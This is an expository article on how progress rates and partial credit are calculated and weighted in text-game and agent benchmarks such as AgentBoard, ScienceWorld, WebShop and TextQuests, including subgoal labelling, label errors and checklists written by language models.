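# Progress Rates and Partial Credit in Text-Based Evaluations of Language-Model Agents

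## Text environments, long tasks and the case for partial credit

A progress rate is a score from 0 to 1 for how much of a task an AI agent completed in one attempt, whether or not it finished. Researchers report it alongside the success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent completed the whole task. Each agent is a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, that reads a description of its situation, picks an action, reads the result and picks again.

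Many of the tests take place in text environments, simulated worlds where the agent reads descriptions of its surroundings and acts by typing commands. These environments leave out the physical side of a task. As Côté, Kádár and colleagues (2018) point out in *TextWorld*, an agent can open a door without turning a knob, so researchers can test planning on its own.

### How an agent acts

In a text environment such as Zork, an adventure game that Infocom released in 1980, the agent receives an observation at each step, types a command and gets feedback, which serves as the next observation. The game begins in a field west of a white house, near a small mailbox. If the agent types "open mailbox", the game prints that there is a leaflet inside, and "take leaflet" brings the reply "Taken." The game's parser matches each command to a change in the world or prints an error.

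Most possible commands in a text game do nothing. Hausknecht, Ammanabrolu and colleagues (2019) estimate in *Interactive Fiction Games* that a vocabulary of 700 words allows 240 billion four-word commands. The parser could interpret perhaps 100 million of them, and perhaps a hundred would change anything at a given moment.

The agent also sees only part of the world, usually the room it is in and the things it carries. At a locked blue chest, it may need to remember a blue key it passed some rooms ago. A language model's only record of earlier steps is its prompt, the text it receives before each choice. *AgentBoard* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a set of nine agent tests built around the progress rate, fills the prompt with instructions, a worked example, the goal and the history so far. When the history exceeds the model's limit, *AgentBoard* drops the oldest steps.

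A run is one attempt by an agent at one task. It ends when the agent completes the task, when a mistake ends the game, or when the agent uses up its step budget, the maximum number of actions the evaluation allows. Ma and colleagues allow up to 30 steps. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) allow 100 in *TALES*, a collection of five families of text games, and say they set this limit because of cost.

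### The main environments

*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) takes six types of household chore from a visual simulator and builds a text version of each room. The agent might have to cool a tomato before putting it on a table, or look at a statue under a lamp, and it often has to search drawers and cabinets first. Any command that fails returns "Nothing happens", whatever the reason.

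*ScienceWorld* (Wang, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) sets 30 school science tasks in ten connected locations with simulated heat, electricity, chemistry and plant life. In one task, the agent must find out whether a metal fork conducts electricity. It finds the fork in the kitchen, wires it into a circuit with a light bulb in the workshop, and puts it in one of two boxes according to the result.

*BabyAI* (2018) is a simpler environment, a grid of balls, boxes, keys and doors in which the agent sees only the cells in front of it. The original had no text observations. *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning* (2023) introduced a text version that describes each view in stock phrases. *BALROG* (2024), a suite of game tests, lists these phrases, such as "You see a" followed by an object and its location.

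The PDDL games are named after the Planning Domain Definition Language, a formal notation for planning problems. Each problem has objects, a starting state and a goal. *PDDLGym* (Silver and Chitnis, 2020) turned such problems into interactive environments that give a reward of 1 when the whole goal is met and 0 otherwise. Ma and colleagues translated four of the games into plain English, in which the agent stacks blocks, carries balls between rooms, mixes cocktails or changes tyres.

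WebShop is a simulated online shop with 1.18 million real products. In *WebShop*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022) give the agent a written request for a product, such as waterproof black-and-blue sneakers with soft soles for under 90 dollars. The agent searches, clicks through pages and chooses options, and the run ends when it buys something.

The remaining environments are adventure games. TextWorld generates them automatically, so a researcher can set the number of rooms or the length of the quest. In the TextWorld games in *TALES*, the agent must find ingredients and follow a recipe. Hausknecht and colleagues built Jericho, an interface to games that people wrote for human players, including Zork and other Infocom titles. *TextQuests* (2025) uses it to run 25 of the Infocom games. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) notes that the puzzles and language of these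 games follow no common grammar. Each game also awards points by its own rules. The maximum score in Zork I is 350, and *Playing With AI* (2026) treats the score as a rough indicator of progress.

Task length varies widely. Cui and colleagues give the average length of a walkthrough, a known solution written out command by command, for four of the environments. Ma and colleagues list a typical number of turns for their own versions of the other three.

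| Environment | What the agent does | Steps | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Buys a product that fits a request | 3 | Ma and colleagues |
| ALFWorld | Household chores | 6 | Cui and colleagues |
| BabyAI, text version | Finds and moves objects on a grid | 10 | Ma and colleagues |
| TextWorld | Cooks from a recipe | 14 | Cui and colleagues |
| PDDL games | Solves planning puzzles | 20 | Ma and colleagues |
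| ScienceWorld | School science experiments | 42 | Cui and colleagues |
| Jericho | Plays human-written adventure games | 87 | Cui and colleagues |

The Jericho average covers a wide range, from 17 steps to more than 500. Length matters because errors accumulate. Suppose an agent picks the right command 98% of the time and can never recover from a mistake. It would finish about 89% of six-step tasks and about 17% of 87-step tasks. Real agents can often recover, but their completion rate also falls as tasks get longer.

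### One task, scored two ways

Ma and colleagues explain their scoring with the ALFWorld task "Put a clean egg in the microwave." They divide it into four subgoals, each worth a quarter of the total: open the fridge, take the egg, clean the egg in the sink, and put the egg in the microwave. A subgoal is a labelled intermediate condition that earns credit when the agent meets it. Some benchmarks call it a checkpoint or milestone.

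In a sample run by GPT-4, the second command opened the fridge, which held an egg among other food, and the progress rate rose from 0 to 0.25. Picking up the egg would raise it to 0.5. Walking to the sink would add nothing, since it is not on the list, but washing the egg would raise the rate to 0.75. If the agent then wandered around the kitchen with the clean egg until its step budget ran out, the run would count as a failure in the success rate, just like a run in which the agent never touched the fridge, but its progress rate would still be 0.75. A score above zero for a run that did not complete its task is called partial credit.

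A model's progress rate is the average of its runs' final scores. Four runs that end at 1, 0.75, 0.25 and 0 give a progress rate of 50% and a success rate of 25%.

Partial credit was in use before language-model agents. In 2019 Hausknecht and colleagues divided each agent's points by the maximum for the game and averaged the results over 32 Jericho games. An agent issuing random commands reached 1.8%, and the best trained agent reached 10.7%. Shridhar and colleagues reported a similar measure for ALFWorld, taken from the visual benchmark on which ALFWorld is based. If the task is to put a hot potato on the countertop, an agent that puts any potato there gets a third of the credit.

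### The argument from near-zero success rates

When nearly every run fails, the success rate reveals little about how models differ. Ma and colleagues give two small models from 2023 as an example. Llama2-13b and Mistral-7b had similar success rates, 2.1% and 3.9%, but their progress rates were 18.9% and 24.6%. Two results weaken this example. Both measures put the models in the same order, and when Ma and colleagues repeated the runs, the success rates also separated them, at 3.6% for Mistral-7b and 0.6% for the Llama model, with margins of 0.2 points or less.

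Their Jericho results are better evidence for partial credit. Of the 19 models they tested, 13 completed none of the 20 game tasks, so the success rate cannot rank those 13. Among those 13, progress rates ranged from 0% for CodeLlama-13b to 20.4% for Claude 2. With so few tasks, small gaps mean little (GPT-3.5's progress rate moved by almost ten points either way between repeats), but the gap between 0% and 20% is hard to attribute to chance.

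Those models are long out of date, but the problem has returned with harder tests, mostly outside text games. On *MacAgentBench* (2026), a test of agents on Apple desktop computers, two agents each completed two of the 140 tasks that involve several applications (1.4%). Their partial scores were 12.9% and 8.9%, although an agent can earn some of that credit by leaving existing files alone. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which sets long computer tasks, replaced its predecessor's pass/fail scoring with an average of 27 checkpoints per task. It explains that pass/fail gives the same score to an agent that gets nowhere and one that does most of the work but misses a final check. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) makes the same point by comparing an agent that completes eight of ten subtasks with one that completes only one, and it uses the partial score as its main measure when success is near zero.

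Partial credit also helps show where agents stop. In one Jericho game that Ma and colleagues examined, the agent unlocked its cell door but did not distract the guards, so it never escaped. The success rate for that run is zero, as it would be for an agent that could not open the door. A developer fixing the agent needs to know which failure occurred. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), which tests agents on long jobs at a computer's command line, makes a related case for repeated checkpoints because they show whether an agent's progress continues, stalls or disappears during a run.

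### What an unfinished task is worth

Partial progress may not help the person who set the task. Someone who wanted a clean egg in the microwave gets no use out of a clean egg in the agent's hand, and if an agent earns a third of the credit for leaving a cold potato on the countertop, that doesn't make the potato a third as useful as a hot one.

WebShop scores each purchase by the share of the buyer's requirements it meets. Sneakers that are waterproof, soft-soled and under 90 dollars but in the wrong colour earn 0.75, even though the buyer has to return them. The best agent that Yao and colleagues trained in 2022 averaged 62.4 out of 100 and met every requirement in 28.7% of runs. A reader who saw only the average could easily mistake it for the percentage of runs that met every requirement.

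Progress rate and success rate can rank agents in opposite orders. On tasks that require looking up answers in databases, Ma and colleagues found that CodeLlama-34b had a higher progress rate than the smaller CodeLlama-13b (60.0% against 52.5%) but a much lower success rate (13.3% against 25.0%). They explain that the larger model often failed to issue the closing "finish" command, and they consider it an advantage of the progress rate that such quirks affect it less. That is a fair reading for a developer, since the fault may be easy to repair, but a user who needed answers would still have been better off with the smaller model.

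Some benchmarks limit how much partial completion can raise an agent's score. *TheAgentCompany* (2024), a test on office work, halves the score of any run that doesn't complete the whole task, so a run that earns three quarters of the points scores 0.375. *Bank-World* (2026), which covers banking tasks, gives a run zero if the agent fails a mandatory requirement, whatever else it got right. *WebArena-Pro* (2026) keeps a strict success rate and reports partial completion separately.

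The strength of the objection depends on the task. If the task is to throw away two bars of soap, putting one in the bin is half the job, and a person can do the rest. *Beyond pass@1* recommends its partial score only for tasks where partial completion is "possible and valuable". The strength of the objection also depends on the purpose of the evaluation. Anyone deciding whether to hand a task over to an agent needs to know how often the agent finishes it. A researcher who wants to know whether a new model gets further than the last one has good reason to look at progress, provided the subgoals are real steps toward the goal.

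That proviso raises most of the questions that follow. How do evaluators calculate the score at each step, and who chooses the subgoals and their weights? What can readers infer about the number of finished tasks from an average of, say, 50%? Can an agent earn credit without getting closer to the goal, or keep credit for work it has since undone? Step budgets, shortened tasks and hints can all change the progress rate, so it also matters whether progress rates agree with human judgement and with later success, and how to report them without hiding failures.

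## How a progress rate is calculated at each step

After each action, a scoring program compares the simulated world with the goal and scores the match. The progress rate is the highest score so far in the run. Weights & Biases' *Using Wandb to Launch AgentBoard*, a tutorial for the software that displays the results, explains that the log records a score at every step while the agent receives only the game's reply.

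### The definition

Ma and colleagues define the progress rate in two forms, one for tasks where a program can compare the current state with the goal directly and one for tasks where it can't. In both, s₀ is the state of the world at the start, s₁ is the state after the first action, and so on up to sₜ, the state after the latest action. The goal is g. The function f(s, g) returns a number from 0 to 1 for how closely a state matches the goal, which they call the matching score. The progress rate after t actions, rₜ, is then

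rₜ = max f(sᵢ, g), over all i from 0 to t

The letter i covers every state so far, and "max" takes the highest matching score among them. If the matching scores after each of four actions are 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4, the progress rates are 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. Under this highest-so-far rule, a run keeps its best score even if the agent later undoes the work (a later section discusses what that hides).

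Ma and colleagues use this form for spreadsheet tasks, among others. They prepare a finished sheet, and the matching score is the share of cells whose values match those in the same positions on that sheet. In a sample run, the progress rate rose from 0.47 to 0.49 when the agent calculated the profit for one product.

Household chores are harder to compare this way. An egg in the fridge and an egg in the agent's hand are equally absent from the microwave, so a comparison with the final state could miss the difference between them. For such tasks Ma and colleagues split the goal into K subgoals, g₁, g₂ and so on, and check each one separately:

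rₜ = max (1/K) Σₖ f(sᵢ, gₖ), over all i from 0 to t

Here f returns 1 if a subgoal holds and 0 if it doesn't. Σₖ adds these values over all K subgoals, and dividing by K gives the fraction that hold, so every subgoal has equal weight. If the best state satisfies three of four subgoals, the progress rate is 0.75.

According to the dataset that Ma and colleagues published, ALFWorld, ScienceWorld, BabyAI and Jericho measure progress with subgoals, while the PDDL games and WebShop use a matching score. The average number of subgoals per task ranges from three in ALFWorld to six in Jericho, so completing one subgoal typically raises the score by between a sixth and a third, and smaller steps don't change the score.

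### The egg task, command by command

The table below takes the egg task from the previous section through every command on a direct route to the goal.

| Command | Subgoal the agent meets | Progress rate | Whole task done? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | 0 | No |
| go to fridge 1 | | 0 | No |
| open fridge 1 | Open the fridge | 0.25 | No |
| take egg 1 from fridge 1 | Take the egg | 0.5 | No |
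| go to sinkbasin 1 | | 0.5 | No |
| clean egg 1 using sinkbasin 1 | Clean the egg | 0.75 | No |
| go to microwave 1 | | 0.75 | No |
| open microwave 1 | | 0.75 | No |
| put egg 1 in/on microwave 1 | Put the egg in the microwave | 1 | Yes |

Four of the eight commands raise the score. The other four are just as necessary on this route, but nobody labelled them as subgoals. Opening the fridge, for example, earns a quarter of the total, while opening the microwave earns nothing. An agent that has just washed the egg therefore has the same progress rate as one standing with the egg at the open microwave.

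The run counts as a success only after the last command. ALFWorld sets a success flag when the whole goal is met, and Ma and colleagues use this flag as the last subgoal. If the agent puts the egg in the microwave without washing it, the game does not set the flag and the run stays at 0.5. Only runs that finish the task receive the last share of the score, so an ALFWorld run with four subgoals can receive at most 0.75 in partial credit.

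Because the score is calculated at every step, researchers can also plot it over a run. Ma and colleagues found that the scores of GPT-4 and Claude 2 kept rising over 30 steps in ALFWorld and the PDDL games. The scores of most open-weight models they tested (models whose parameters anyone can download) stopped rising after about six steps. Under the highest-so-far rule, the curve never falls. A level stretch means only that the agent has not beaten its best score; it may be walking to the sink, repeating a useless command or undoing earlier actions.

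### Detecting subgoals in the game's text

The scoring program checks whether the agent has picked up the egg by searching the game's replies for a set phrase, using a regular expression (a search pattern that can leave some characters open). For the task "put a pencil on the desk", Ma and colleagues wrote a pattern for "You pick up the pencil" followed by a number. ALFWorld numbers its objects, so the pattern matches a reply about pencil 1 or pencil 2. In a task with N subgoals, N − 1 are patterns like this and the last is the success flag.

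The labels that come with the dataset of Ma and colleagues are a little different from the subgoals in the paper's egg example. The egg task has three patterns:

- a reply that contains both "you see" and "a egg" with a number (the game does not adjust its articles)
- a reply that contains "You pick up the egg" with a number
- a reply that contains "You clean the egg" with a number

The agent earns the first quarter of the credit for seeing an egg, wherever the egg is. In GPT-4's sample run, giving that credit for opening the fridge would have produced the same score, because the egg came into view when the fridge opened. The scores could differ in a kitchen where the egg was on the countertop. The agent would then earn the credit by walking to the countertop, and would earn nothing for opening a fridge with no egg in it. Giving credit for seeing the egg is better because, if opening the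 fridge were required, an agent that found its egg on the countertop could finish the whole task with a progress rate of 0.75.

Ma and colleagues' conference slides use the same kind of subgoal for the task "put a clean bowl in the fridge". Walking to the countertop brings the score to 0.25 only because the agent sees the bowl there, so the later walk to the sink adds nothing. The remaining steps are scored as they are for the egg.

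Patterns of this kind take little compute and give the same result every time. They work well in ALFWorld because the game builds its replies from a small number of templates. But they can miss progress. When the task is to put two bars of soap in the bin, the patterns cover seeing a bar of soap, picking one up and putting one in the bin, and any bar satisfies them. After binning the first bar, the agent has met three of the four subgoals and has a progress rate of 0.75, though the task is only half done. Finding, carrying and binning the second bar adds nothing until the success flag is set.

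A task with a desk lamp gives credit for seeing two objects. If the task is to look at a bowl under the lamp, the agent must see a bowl, pick it up and see a lamp, and the success flag covers the rest. Seeing the bowl and the lamp is enough for half of the score. Weights & Biases describe a run in which GPT-3.5 Turbo found both objects but then kept searching the room instead of switching the lamp on. A developer can spot the problem at once in the log, but judging by the score alone, the agent would seem halfway to finishing.

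In ScienceWorld the patterns also match sentences the game prints. In one task, the agent must find the animal with the longest life span among those outdoors. The data page of Ma and colleagues lists two subgoals for this task, the replies "You move to the outside." and "You focus on the crocodile egg." With equal weights, going outside is worth half the score. For a task about freezing orange juice, Ma and colleagues include a pattern that matches a thermometer reading in degrees Celsius. The pattern accepts numbers above and below zero, so a reading of 20 degrees earns the same credit as a reading of −5. It detects that the agent took a temperature but not whether the juice is getting colder, although a further subgoal requires solid orange juice.

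### The matching score in planning puzzles

The PDDL games need no text patterns. Their formal notation describes every state as a list of simple facts, such as "Block A is on the table", and describes the goal in the same way. If G is the set of conditions in the goal and P is the set of facts that hold in the current state, the matching score is

f = |G ∩ P| / |G|

The sign ∩ picks out what the two sets have in common, and the vertical bars count the members of a set. In other words, f is the number of goal conditions that hold now, divided by the number of all goal conditions. Facts that the goal does not mention have no effect. Ma and colleagues give the example of a goal with two conditions, that block A is on block B and that block B is on the table. If both blocks are on the table, one condition holds and the matching score is 0.5. (Blocks may well start out that way, and a later section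 deals with conditions that hold before the agent has done anything.)

The paper calls this form continuous, but when there are two conditions, the score can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. The score can also stay the same for a long time, since the agent often needs several actions to meet one condition.

The matching score and the progress rate can differ, as in a slightly longer puzzle where the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. At the start, B is on top of A, and C stands alone. The agent can hold one block at a time. It puts B on the table and stacks A on B, then discovers that B should have gone onto C first and has to take A off again.

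| Actions so far | Latest action | Matching score | Progress rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Stacks A on B | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | Lifts A off B | 0 | 0.5 |
| 8 | Stacks B on C | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | Stacks A on B | 1 | 1 |

The agent was right to lift A off B, although this lowered the matching score to 0. The highest-so-far rule is useful here because it does not penalize the agent for a necessary step. However, it also hides the mistake, because the progress rate stays at 0.5 from the fourth action to the ninth, while the agent goes from a tower on the wrong base to no tower and then to a correct base.

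The agent earns a full score only when both conditions hold at the same time. After eight actions, it has had A on B at one moment and B on C at another. Its progress rate is still 0.5, which is correct because it has never completed the tower.

### Subgoals met at different times

The printed formula for subgoals likewise counts the subgoals that hold in each single state and keeps the highest count. Household chores can't be scored this way in practice, because an egg that is in the microwave is no longer in the agent's hand. If the four subgoals of the egg example were conditions on one state, at most three of them could hold at the end, and a perfect run would score 0.75. An agent that closed the fridge after taking the egg would complete the task with a score of 0.5. If the subgoals were text patterns, most replies would match one or none, because a reply usually reports a single event,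 and the score would hardly exceed 0.25.

The scores that Ma and colleagues report follow a different rule, in which a subgoal keeps counting once the agent has attained it. In the bowl task, the progress rate rises by a quarter with each new subgoal and reaches 1, although the agent no longer holds the bowl by then. Their slides describe the rate as the percentage of subgoals attained. A sample from a Jericho game in the paper is also consistent with this rule. At step 29 the agent takes a shower, and the progress rate rises from 0.43 to 0.57, which fits a move from three of seven subgoals to four. The game's reply mentions only the shower, so the other three subgoals must have come from earlier replies.

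A formula that fits these numbers takes the maximum for each subgoal first and the average afterwards:

rₜ = (1/K) Σₖ max f(sᵢ, gₖ), with the maximum over all i from 0 to t

Once the agent has met a subgoal, that subgoal's share stays in the score regardless of the others. This version can never give a lower score than the printed one, because subgoals that hold together in one state have each held at some time, though subgoals met at different times may never hold together. On a more charitable reading of the original, a "state" includes the full record of the game's replies so far, so a message that appeared at step 3 is still part of the state at step 20. The printed formula then gives the same results as this version, and its maximum is redundant because the count of messages can't fall.

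AI Habitat's *pddl_sensors*, a documentation page for a simulator of robots in virtual homes, explicitly describes a measure of whether the agent completed a given stage "at ANY point in the episode" and a separate measure of whether it satisfied all the goal conditions.

Anyone who writes a new scorer from the formulas has to choose between counting the conditions met in a single state and adding up conditions met at different moments. The correct choice depends on the task. With household subgoals, counting within single states would lower the scores of agents that completed every subgoal. With the block puzzle, adding up conditions from different moments would give the agent a full score after eight actions, even though it had not built the tower.

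None of these formulas depends on the order in which the agent meets the subgoals, although Ma and colleagues describe the subgoals as a sequence in which each one leads to the next. Usually the game enforces the order, since the agent can't wash an egg that it hasn't found. In the lamp task it does not, and an agent that happens to see the lamp before the bowl should get the same credit as one that sees the bowl first.

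### Final checklists and weighted sums

A simpler method is to go through a checklist once, after the run ends. The score is the share of items that hold in the last state, regardless of the order in which they were met. In the block puzzle, this is the matching score of the last state, without the highest-so-far rule. If the step budget had run out after seven actions, with B in the agent's grip and the other two blocks on the table, the checklist score would be 0 and the progress rate would be 0.5.

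A checklist for the final state also needs different items. It can't include "open the fridge" or "take the egg", because a good agent may have closed the fridge again and will have put the egg down. The remaining items are that the egg is clean and that it is in the microwave. An agent that ends its run with a dirty egg in its hand gets 0 on this list but has a progress rate of 0.5. A final checklist therefore gives less information about how far the agent got before it failed, and more about the state of the kitchen at the end.

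*Beyond pass@1* adds weights. Its Graceful Degradation Score, or GDS, applies to computer work such as repairing code or merging files:

GDS = Σᵢ wᵢ × cᵢ

Here i runs through the subtasks, cᵢ is 1 if the agent completed subtask i correctly and 0 otherwise, and wᵢ is the subtask's weight, with all weights adding up to 1. The scoring program checks the files as they are when the run ends, so there is no highest-so-far rule. In one task, the agent must repair a program that sends too many queries to a database. It earns 0.25 for finding the cause, 0.35 for a fix that reduces the queries, 0.20 for keeping the data intact and 0.20 for passing the test suite. An agent that finds the cause and reduces the queries but damages the data and fails the tests scores 0.60. With equal weights it would score 0.50, and the GDS would be the same as a plain final checklist.

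The tasks in *Beyond pass@1* list their subtasks from simplest to hardest, but the sum doesn't reflect that order either. A program that inspects the final files can score finding the cause of a fault only if the agent leaves some trace of having found it, such as in a note or the repair itself.

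## How subgoals and their weights are chosen

Whoever writes a list of subgoals decides which steps of a task earn credit and how much each is worth. Two people can decide differently about the same task, so the same run can receive very different scores. ScienceWorld, for example, has built-in subgoals for every task, and Ma and colleagues wrote a second set to replace them.

### Two lists for freezing orange juice

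ScienceWorld awards points while the agent works. Wang and colleagues gave each task required subgoals and between 2 and 15 optional ones, such as turning on the stove. The optional subgoals are mainly there to help train agents that learn by trial and error, which would have little to learn from if they got no reward until they finished. The small rewards guide them towards a standard solution.

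When the task is to freeze orange juice, the required subgoals come in a fixed order:

1. focus on the juice
2. the juice is liquid
3. the juice is solid

The agent uses the command "focus on" to declare which object it intends to work with. Wang and colleagues include it because they want agents to complete tasks intentionally. The task also has five optional subgoals: being in the same place as the juice, having the juice alone in a container, having it in the fridge, having it in the freezer, and cooling it by at least 5 degrees. According to Ma and colleagues, completing the required subgoals is enough for the full 100 points, while an optional subgoal is worth very little, for example one point.

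Their replacement has five subgoals, each worth a fifth of the score. The agent has to enter the kitchen, open the freezer, open the fridge, take a temperature and see solid orange juice.

In a hypothetical run, an agent does nearly everything right but never types "focus on orange juice", and it runs out of steps while the juice is cold but still liquid. The table shows this run's scores under both lists, with one point for each optional subgoal.

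| What the agent does | Built-in points (out of 100) | Five equal subgoals |
|---|---|---|
| Walks into the kitchen, where the juice is | 1 | 0.2 |
| Opens the fridge and finds the juice in a cup of its own | 2 | 0.2 |
| Opens the freezer | 0 | 0.2 |
| Moves the juice to the freezer | 1 | 0 |
| Waits, then measures that the juice has cooled by 6 degrees | 1 | 0.2 |
| Total | 5 | 0.8 |

On a scale from 0 to 1, the run scores 0.05 with the built-in points and 0.8 with the equal subgoals. One extra command to focus on the juice while it was liquid would have closed most of the gap, because it would have met the first two required subgoals. Assuming that the three required subgoals share the 100 points equally, the built-in score would have been about 0.7, and the equal-subgoal score would still have been 0.8.

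The two lists can also give different scores for a finished job. If the agent waits long enough for the juice to freeze but still hasn't used the focus command, it scores 1 with the equal subgoals. With the built-in points it stays at 0.05, because it never met the first subgoal in the sequence. The original instructions tell the agent to focus first, so that agent ignored an instruction, but the instructions that Ma and colleagues wrote leave this step out.

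A different agent might focus on the juice, freeze it and never touch the thermometer. It would earn all the built-in points but only 0.8 with the equal subgoals. Ma and colleagues count a ScienceWorld run as a success only if its progress rate is 1, so they would record a failure, with the juice frozen solid. (Their instructions do ask the agent to monitor the temperature.)

Ma and colleagues replaced the built-in points because they found them too low for agents that had done useful work. They think finding the juice deserves more than a token point because it is necessary and tests whether the agent can get around the house. They also object that an agent that misses the first required subgoal can score almost nothing, whatever it does afterwards. The run in the table supports them, since the agent scored only 0.05 even though it just needed to wait a little longer and type one more command.

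But equal weights are also a choice, and here they give the agent a generous score of 0.8 even though the juice hasn't frozen. Three of the four subgoals it met were entering a room and opening two doors. Freezing the juice is the goal of the task, but it counts no more than opening the fridge.

WebShop scores can change a lot under a different scoring rule, even when the requirements stay the same. WebShop's own rule scores only the product the agent buys. Ma and colleagues average three scores: one for the best product in the search results, one for the product page the agent opens (with the best available options), and one for the final order. Under WebShop's rule, the earlier sneakers in the wrong colour score 0.75. If the right pair was in the search results and the agent's only mistake was picking the wrong colour, the three scores are 1, 1 and 0.75, and the average is 0.92. An agent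 that opened the right pair's page but never bought the shoes would score 0 under WebShop's rule and 0.67 under the averaging rule.

### Why game points are a poor guide

Adventure games already award points, and Hausknecht and colleagues scored agents by dividing the points they earned by the maximum. However, the games' designers chose those points to entertain players. *TextQuests* explains that points in Infocom's games often reward exploration and cleverness, or give people a reason to play again. In Zork I, for example, the player earns many of the points by collecting treasures and putting them in a trophy case. An agent that explores widely and collects treasures can therefore score higher than one that is solving the puzzles required to finish the game.

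The mismatch is clearest in the mystery games. The Witness, a murder mystery, has as many as 30 possible endings, so its points can't track a single sequence of events. *TextQuests* compares final scores across several games and finds that players can often finish The Witness and Moonmist without coming near the maximum score. Dividing a player's score by the maximum would then make a finished game look incomplete.

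*TextQuests* replaces the points with labelled checkpoints, which are puzzles and events that a player must get through to finish the game. A game's progress score is the percentage of its checkpoints that the agent has completed, under the highest-so-far rule. The benchmark score is the plain average over the 25 games.

The highest-so-far rule matters in *TextQuests* because agents can return to any earlier point in the game, as people do with saved games. An agent that goes back 40 steps to try another approach loses the checkpoints it passed in those steps but keeps the credit for them.

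Within a game, every checkpoint counts equally toward the score, whether it takes two commands or two hundred. The average across games also gives each game equal weight, so a checkpoint counts for more in a game with fewer checkpoints. If one game had 10 checkpoints and another had 50, a single checkpoint would add 10 percentage points to the first game's score and 2 to the second's.

*TextQuests* plots both the checkpoint score and the points for an ideal walkthrough, and the checkpoint score shows more accurately how close the player is to the end. Choosing the checkpoints still requires judgement. In a game with 30 endings, the evaluator has to decide which endings count as finishing before working out which events are necessary.

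Ma and colleagues also did not use the games' own points. They wrote a new, shorter goal for each Jericho game and labelled the steps towards it. In Zork I, the agent has to find a way into the house, go inside, find the living room, discover a trap door and find the entrance to the dungeon.

### When a task has several solutions

A list of subgoals usually describes one way to do a task, and an agent may find another. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent in ScienceWorld can melt ice on a stove, over a campfire or by leaving it on the kitchen counter. The simulator only has to check whether the ice has melted.

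Suppose an evaluator assumes the agent will use the stove for this task and writes five equally weighted subgoals: enter the kitchen, put the ice in a pot, put the pot on the stove, switch on the stove, and see liquid water. An agent that leaves the ice on the counter until it melts meets only the first and last subgoals, so it scores 0.4 despite completing the task. An agent that meets the first four but runs out of steps before the ice melts scores 0.8, so it ranks above the agent that completed the task.

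The built-in points handle this better. The agent at the counter misses a few optional points for the stove, but it can still collect the full 100 from the required subgoals. The tiny weights that Ma and colleagues criticise therefore have an advantage, because an agent that takes an unusual route loses almost no points. If every step carries equal weight, an agent loses a full share of the score for each step it skips, even if it didn't need that step.

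Ma and colleagues solved the problem by changing the tasks. Where an agent could vaporize a liquid with either a stove or a blast furnace, they told it to use the stove. Where several rooms had thermometers, they specified the room. They rewrote 36 of the 90 ScienceWorld tasks they used (40%), along with four BabyAI tasks. They correctly describe this as less than 5% of the whole benchmark, but readers looking only at the ScienceWorld results need the 40% figure. They also say the changes don't affect difficulty. That is harder to accept for the orange juice task, because the new instructions name the room and list the tools, which the agent originally had to work out itself.

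An agent can meet a fixed set of subgoals through different actions. In a BabyAI task where the agent must go to a red ball behind it, the subgoals are to find the ball and to reach it. The agent earns full credit whether it turns round and walks straight there or wanders over to a grey box first. Fixed subgoals are a problem only when a route replaces one of them with something else.

One option for an evaluator who doesn't want to rewrite tasks is to write a separate list of subgoals for each known solution and give the agent its best score on any of them. The melting task would have a stove list, a campfire list and a counter list, and the agent at the counter would get full credit. This takes more work, and it fails when an agent finds a solution that nobody thought of. Wang and colleagues describe a similar difficulty in earlier research on written science explanations. Researchers who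 compared each explanation with a single reference answer underestimated its quality by up to 40%, but writing alternatives was so expensive that they had added only one or two per question.

The other option is to give credit only for steps that every solution shares, as *TextQuests* does with its necessary checkpoints. This works well in a game where a locked door blocks the way and only one key opens it, but badly in a flexible simulator. The three ways of melting ice share little beyond finding the ice and ending up with water, and a list of two subgoals is hardly more informative than the success rate.

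### Errors in the labels

People who write subgoals by hand also make mistakes, so Ma and colleagues checked their labels in three rounds. In the first, each annotator reviewed all of their own work. In the second, two annotators inspected a sample of tasks from each environment. In the third, someone who knew the tasks well reviewed another sample. The inspectors played through a task and watched the score after each step. If a change seemed unreasonable, more annotators discussed whether to alter the subgoals.

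In the second round, the inspectors found errors in 25% of the sampled Jericho tasks, 10% of the ALFWorld tasks, 5% of the PDDL tasks and 4.2% of the BabyAI tasks, but none in ScienceWorld or WebShop. The team looked for the cause of each error and corrected every task with the same fault, so these percentages describe the labels before correction.

The figures are rough because the samples were small. There are only 20 Jericho tasks, so 25% means five tasks at most. A result of zero also doesn't rule out a high error rate. If a fifth of the labels in an environment were wrong, a random sample of ten would still contain no errors about one time in nine.

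At least one mistake remains in the ScienceWorld tasks. The agent has to measure gallium's melting point, then focus on an orange box if it is above 10 degrees and on a yellow box if it is below 50. Gallium melts at about 30 degrees, so both instructions apply, but only the orange box earns credit. An agent that does everything correctly and chooses the yellow box loses one of seven subgoals and fails the task.

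Jericho probably had the most errors because each game has its own plot and text, and the annotator has to invent the goal as well as the steps. In ALFWorld, one pattern can serve many tasks.

### Checklists written by language models

Labelling subgoals by hand is slow, and in 2024 Ma and colleagues listed it as a limitation of their work. They had considered using language models but judged that the models of the time could not write accurate subgoals. By 2026 other researchers were using models to write lists of subgoals, to decide whether an agent had met each one, or both. They tested agents that use software tools, but the method would suit any environment that produces a written log.

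*Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (Qin, Yin and Wang, 2026) describes a method in which a language model writes and scores the entire checklist. People write the rules for a good checklist once, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 applies them to each task, using the task's instructions and the official test program that decides whether a run passes. The model writes the list without seeing a run or a reference solution, so it can't tailor the items to what one agent did, and they have to apply to any valid solution. Each item must quote the instructions word for word, and a simple program checks that the quotation appears there. The model wrote 713 items for 87 tasks, with a median of eight per task.

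A second model, GPT-5.4-mini, reads the log of a run and answers yes or no for each item, or abstains if the log doesn't contain enough evidence. The score is the share of yes answers among the yes and no answers, so all the items that the model could decide have equal weight. In one task on sales data, three failed runs were judged to have met three, five and nine of the nine requirements. The run with nine failed because the official test rejected the file it saved. Qin and colleagues therefore offer a version of the score that adds the test result as one more item, which lowers that run's score from 1 to 0.9.

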